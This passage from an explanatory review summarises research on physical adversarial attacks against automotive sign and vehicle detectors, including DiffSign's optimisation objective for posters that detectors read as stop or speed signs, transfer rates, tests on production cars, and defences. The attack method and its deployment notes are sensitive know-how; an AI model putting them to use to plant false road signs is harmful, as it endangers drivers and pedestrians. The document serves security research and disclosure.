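Memory can't be the only reason the cars resisted attacks, because C1 resisted every attack without it and the only successful attacks were against a sign reader that had it. Memory may still have helped C2, C3 and C4 resist some of the other attacks, but the test can't show this because nobody could switch the memory off and repeat the drive.

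C2's failure is more striking at such a low speed. A car takes about 13 seconds to cover 30 metres at 5 mph, so the detector gets 13 one-second windows, compared with about two at 30 mph. A pattern that hides the sign in 90% of windows would hide it for the whole approach about 24% of the time at 5 mph and 79% at 30 mph. Even if the true success rate against C2 was only 37%, the lowest that three successes out of three allow, the pattern must have worked in about 93% of windows. C2's detector must therefore have missed the sign almost all the way, so the memory had nothing to store. Because the attack is harder at low speed, some of the 28 failed combinations might have worked at normal road speeds.

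The scoring may have helped C1. An attack failed if the car showed the stop sign before passing it, and a brief display may have been enough. If so, C1 also needed only one good detection, even though it would not have kept the sign in memory for long.

Maps can't explain the results, because no map would contain a sign that researchers had just put up on a roof. The simplest remaining explanation is that patterns computed on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN often don't transfer to the cars' networks. That would account for C1 and also fit the uneven results on C2, where RP2 worked only when computed on one source model and SIB only when computed on the other. Wang and colleagues mention other possible reasons for C2's weakness, such as an older network design or a detector tuned to avoid false alarms. Such a detector would need a high confidence threshold, so a pattern would not have to lower the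 sign's score very far to hide it.

### Pictures that a car reads as signs

Appearing attacks should be more dangerous than hiding attacks, based on the measures that include memory. When Wang and colleagues compared SIB's two attacks on YOLOv3 frame by frame, hiding succeeded about three times as often as appearing. But with memory included, appearing succeeded 87.6% of the time and hiding 45.1%. In transfer to other detectors, appearing succeeded 64.2% of the time and hiding 12.4%.

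In a press statement (UC Irvine, 2025), Ningfei Wang, who led the study, said that memory makes faking a stop sign "much easier than we expected". The statement also suggests that the team made production cars detect false signs. In the paper, however, the team tested only hiding attacks on production cars, and the results for appearing attacks come from research detectors.

An overlapping team tested an appearing attack on two production cars later that year. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, describe DiffSign, which uses a text-to-image model to make a picture that looks like street art or an advertisement to people but like a traffic sign to a detector. The attacker describes a sign but replaces its most recognisable features, for example by asking for a painted ghost instead of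 the word STOP. DiffSign then adjusts the model's inputs to minimise

$$L = L_s + \lambda L_d , \qquad L_d = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{b=1}^{k} \max(0, \; \tau - p_b)^2 .$$

Here $p_b$ is the score for the target sign in box $b$, $\tau$ is the detector's confidence threshold, and $k$ is the number of boxes considered, chosen for their overlap with the picture. $L_d$ falls to zero once all $k$ boxes pass the threshold. $L_s$ measures how poorly the picture matches the part of the description that replaced the sign's real features. Without $L_d$, the pictures fooled YOLOv5 only 0.9% of the time. Without $L_s$, they still fooled it, but many contained readable text such as "STOP".

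Ma and colleagues printed the pictures as posters 60 centimetres wide and filmed them outdoors from up to 30 metres away. YOLOv5 reported a stop sign in 85.4% of frames in sunshine, 74.7% under cloud and 47.8% at night. A picture imitating a 5 km/h speed-limit sign worked in more than 96% of frames in all three conditions.

DiffSign also transferred between detectors much better than SIB. In a digital test with eight detectors, it succeeded 82.7% of the time on average, compared with 17.0% for SIB's appearing attack. The SIB attack worked 98.6% of the time on YOLOv3 but rarely on most of the others. Ma and colleagues say they don't know why their pictures transfer so well. One possible reason is that the pictures keep some of a sign's general shape and colour, which many detectors use, whereas SIB's pixel patterns depend on quirks of a single network.

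One of the two production cars couldn't recognize stop signs, so the team tested it with the 5 km/h picture and tested the other car with a picture imitating a "Children Crossing" sign. They drove past each picture ten times, with the picture either straight ahead or off to the side, while someone in the back seat watched the displays. After each run, they moved the car away and made sure the sign was no longer in its memory. The false sign appeared in 97% of runs.

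The cars may have misread the pictures less often than this high rate suggests. If they had sign memory, a picture that worked only half the time over five windows would produce the same result. Ma and colleagues also report no test runs past ordinary pictures of similar shape and colour, which the cars might sometimes have accepted too, so how much of the effect came from the optimisation is unclear.

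DiffSign's disguise was also imperfect. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought that the pictures contained a real sign, and only 41% thought that such a picture was likely to appear in daily life. An attacker could still put one on a billboard or the back of a van without touching a real sign.

The team tried several defences, all on research detectors. NutNet, the best cleaner in the comparison by Zheng's team, lowered DiffSign's success rate to 44%, but the detector then found only 4% of genuine signs. SAC lowered the success rate to 58%. With NAPGuard, which is trained to find natural-looking patches, the sign detector found 97% of genuine signs, but the attack's success rate was still 83%. A cleaner that looks for unnatural patterns has trouble telling DiffSign's pictures from real signs. NutNet's result also shows the risk of choosing a defence by how well it works on pictures of people.

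### Vehicle detection

There is much less evidence on whether camouflage can hide a vehicle from a production car. Researchers have made one production car's adaptive cruise control misjudge the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead, but they needed a large, conspicuous patch on the back of a truck. There appears to be no public test of a production car's own detector on a fully camouflaged car.

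*Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026) describes printing a camouflage and sticking it on a full-size Audi. The researchers computed the pattern on BEVFormer, a camera-only research model also used in the fusion tests. The Audi was only the object to be detected, so the test provides no evidence about Audi's own software. The team photographed the car in its normal paint, in an earlier camouflage and in the new one. Like the scale-model tests, this one had no car in a random pattern for comparison.

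*PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams et al., 2025) tested object detectors on footage of a car with flashing emergency lights, filmed with the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3. The lights are not an adversarial texture, but they also change how the car looks to the camera. SSD detected the car with a confidence of 0.98 when the lights were off, but its confidence fell to 0.03 in one frame when they were on. The confidence of YOLOv9 and Faster R-CNN also dropped below 0.4 at times. The effect was strongest in the dark, and adding a tracker didn't solve the problem.

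Feldman and colleagues had no access to Tesla's detector, so they can't say whether it would have missed the vehicle. But the footage shows that research detectors can miss a car in images from a production camera, even without a computed pattern.

### What carmakers have disclosed

Carmakers publish very little about how they protect their detectors. Wang and colleagues searched the websites and manuals of the 15 best-selling brands in the United States and found that at least 13 use a windscreen camera to read signs. For 12 of them, including every brand they tested, the documents mention only the camera. Some of these cars may also check signs against a map, but buyers have no way to tell.

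Sign memory is the only feature found so far that clearly makes hiding attacks harder, though carmakers may have added it for ordinary reasons, such as keeping a stop sign on the display while a truck blocks the view. It also makes other defences more effective against hiding attacks. Suppose a defence lowers an attack's success rate from 90% to 50% in each of five windows. In a car with sign memory, a hiding attack then succeeds in 3% of approaches instead of 59%, but an appearing attack still succeeds in 97%. To stop false signs, the car would need a much stronger defence or a stricter rule for storing signs in memory.

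Wang and colleagues reported their results to the makers of all four cars, including the two attacks that worked on C2. They don't say whether C2's maker changed anything, and owners and other researchers can't check because the car models are anonymous.

Tesla and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road-safety regulator, gave brief public replies, and neither described a defence. When Feldman and colleagues reported their findings, Tesla thanked them but said that adversarial changes to the environment were "outside the scope of our bug bounty program", which pays people who report security flaws. The regulator said it knew of some driver-assistance systems that "have not responded appropriately" to flashing emergency lights.
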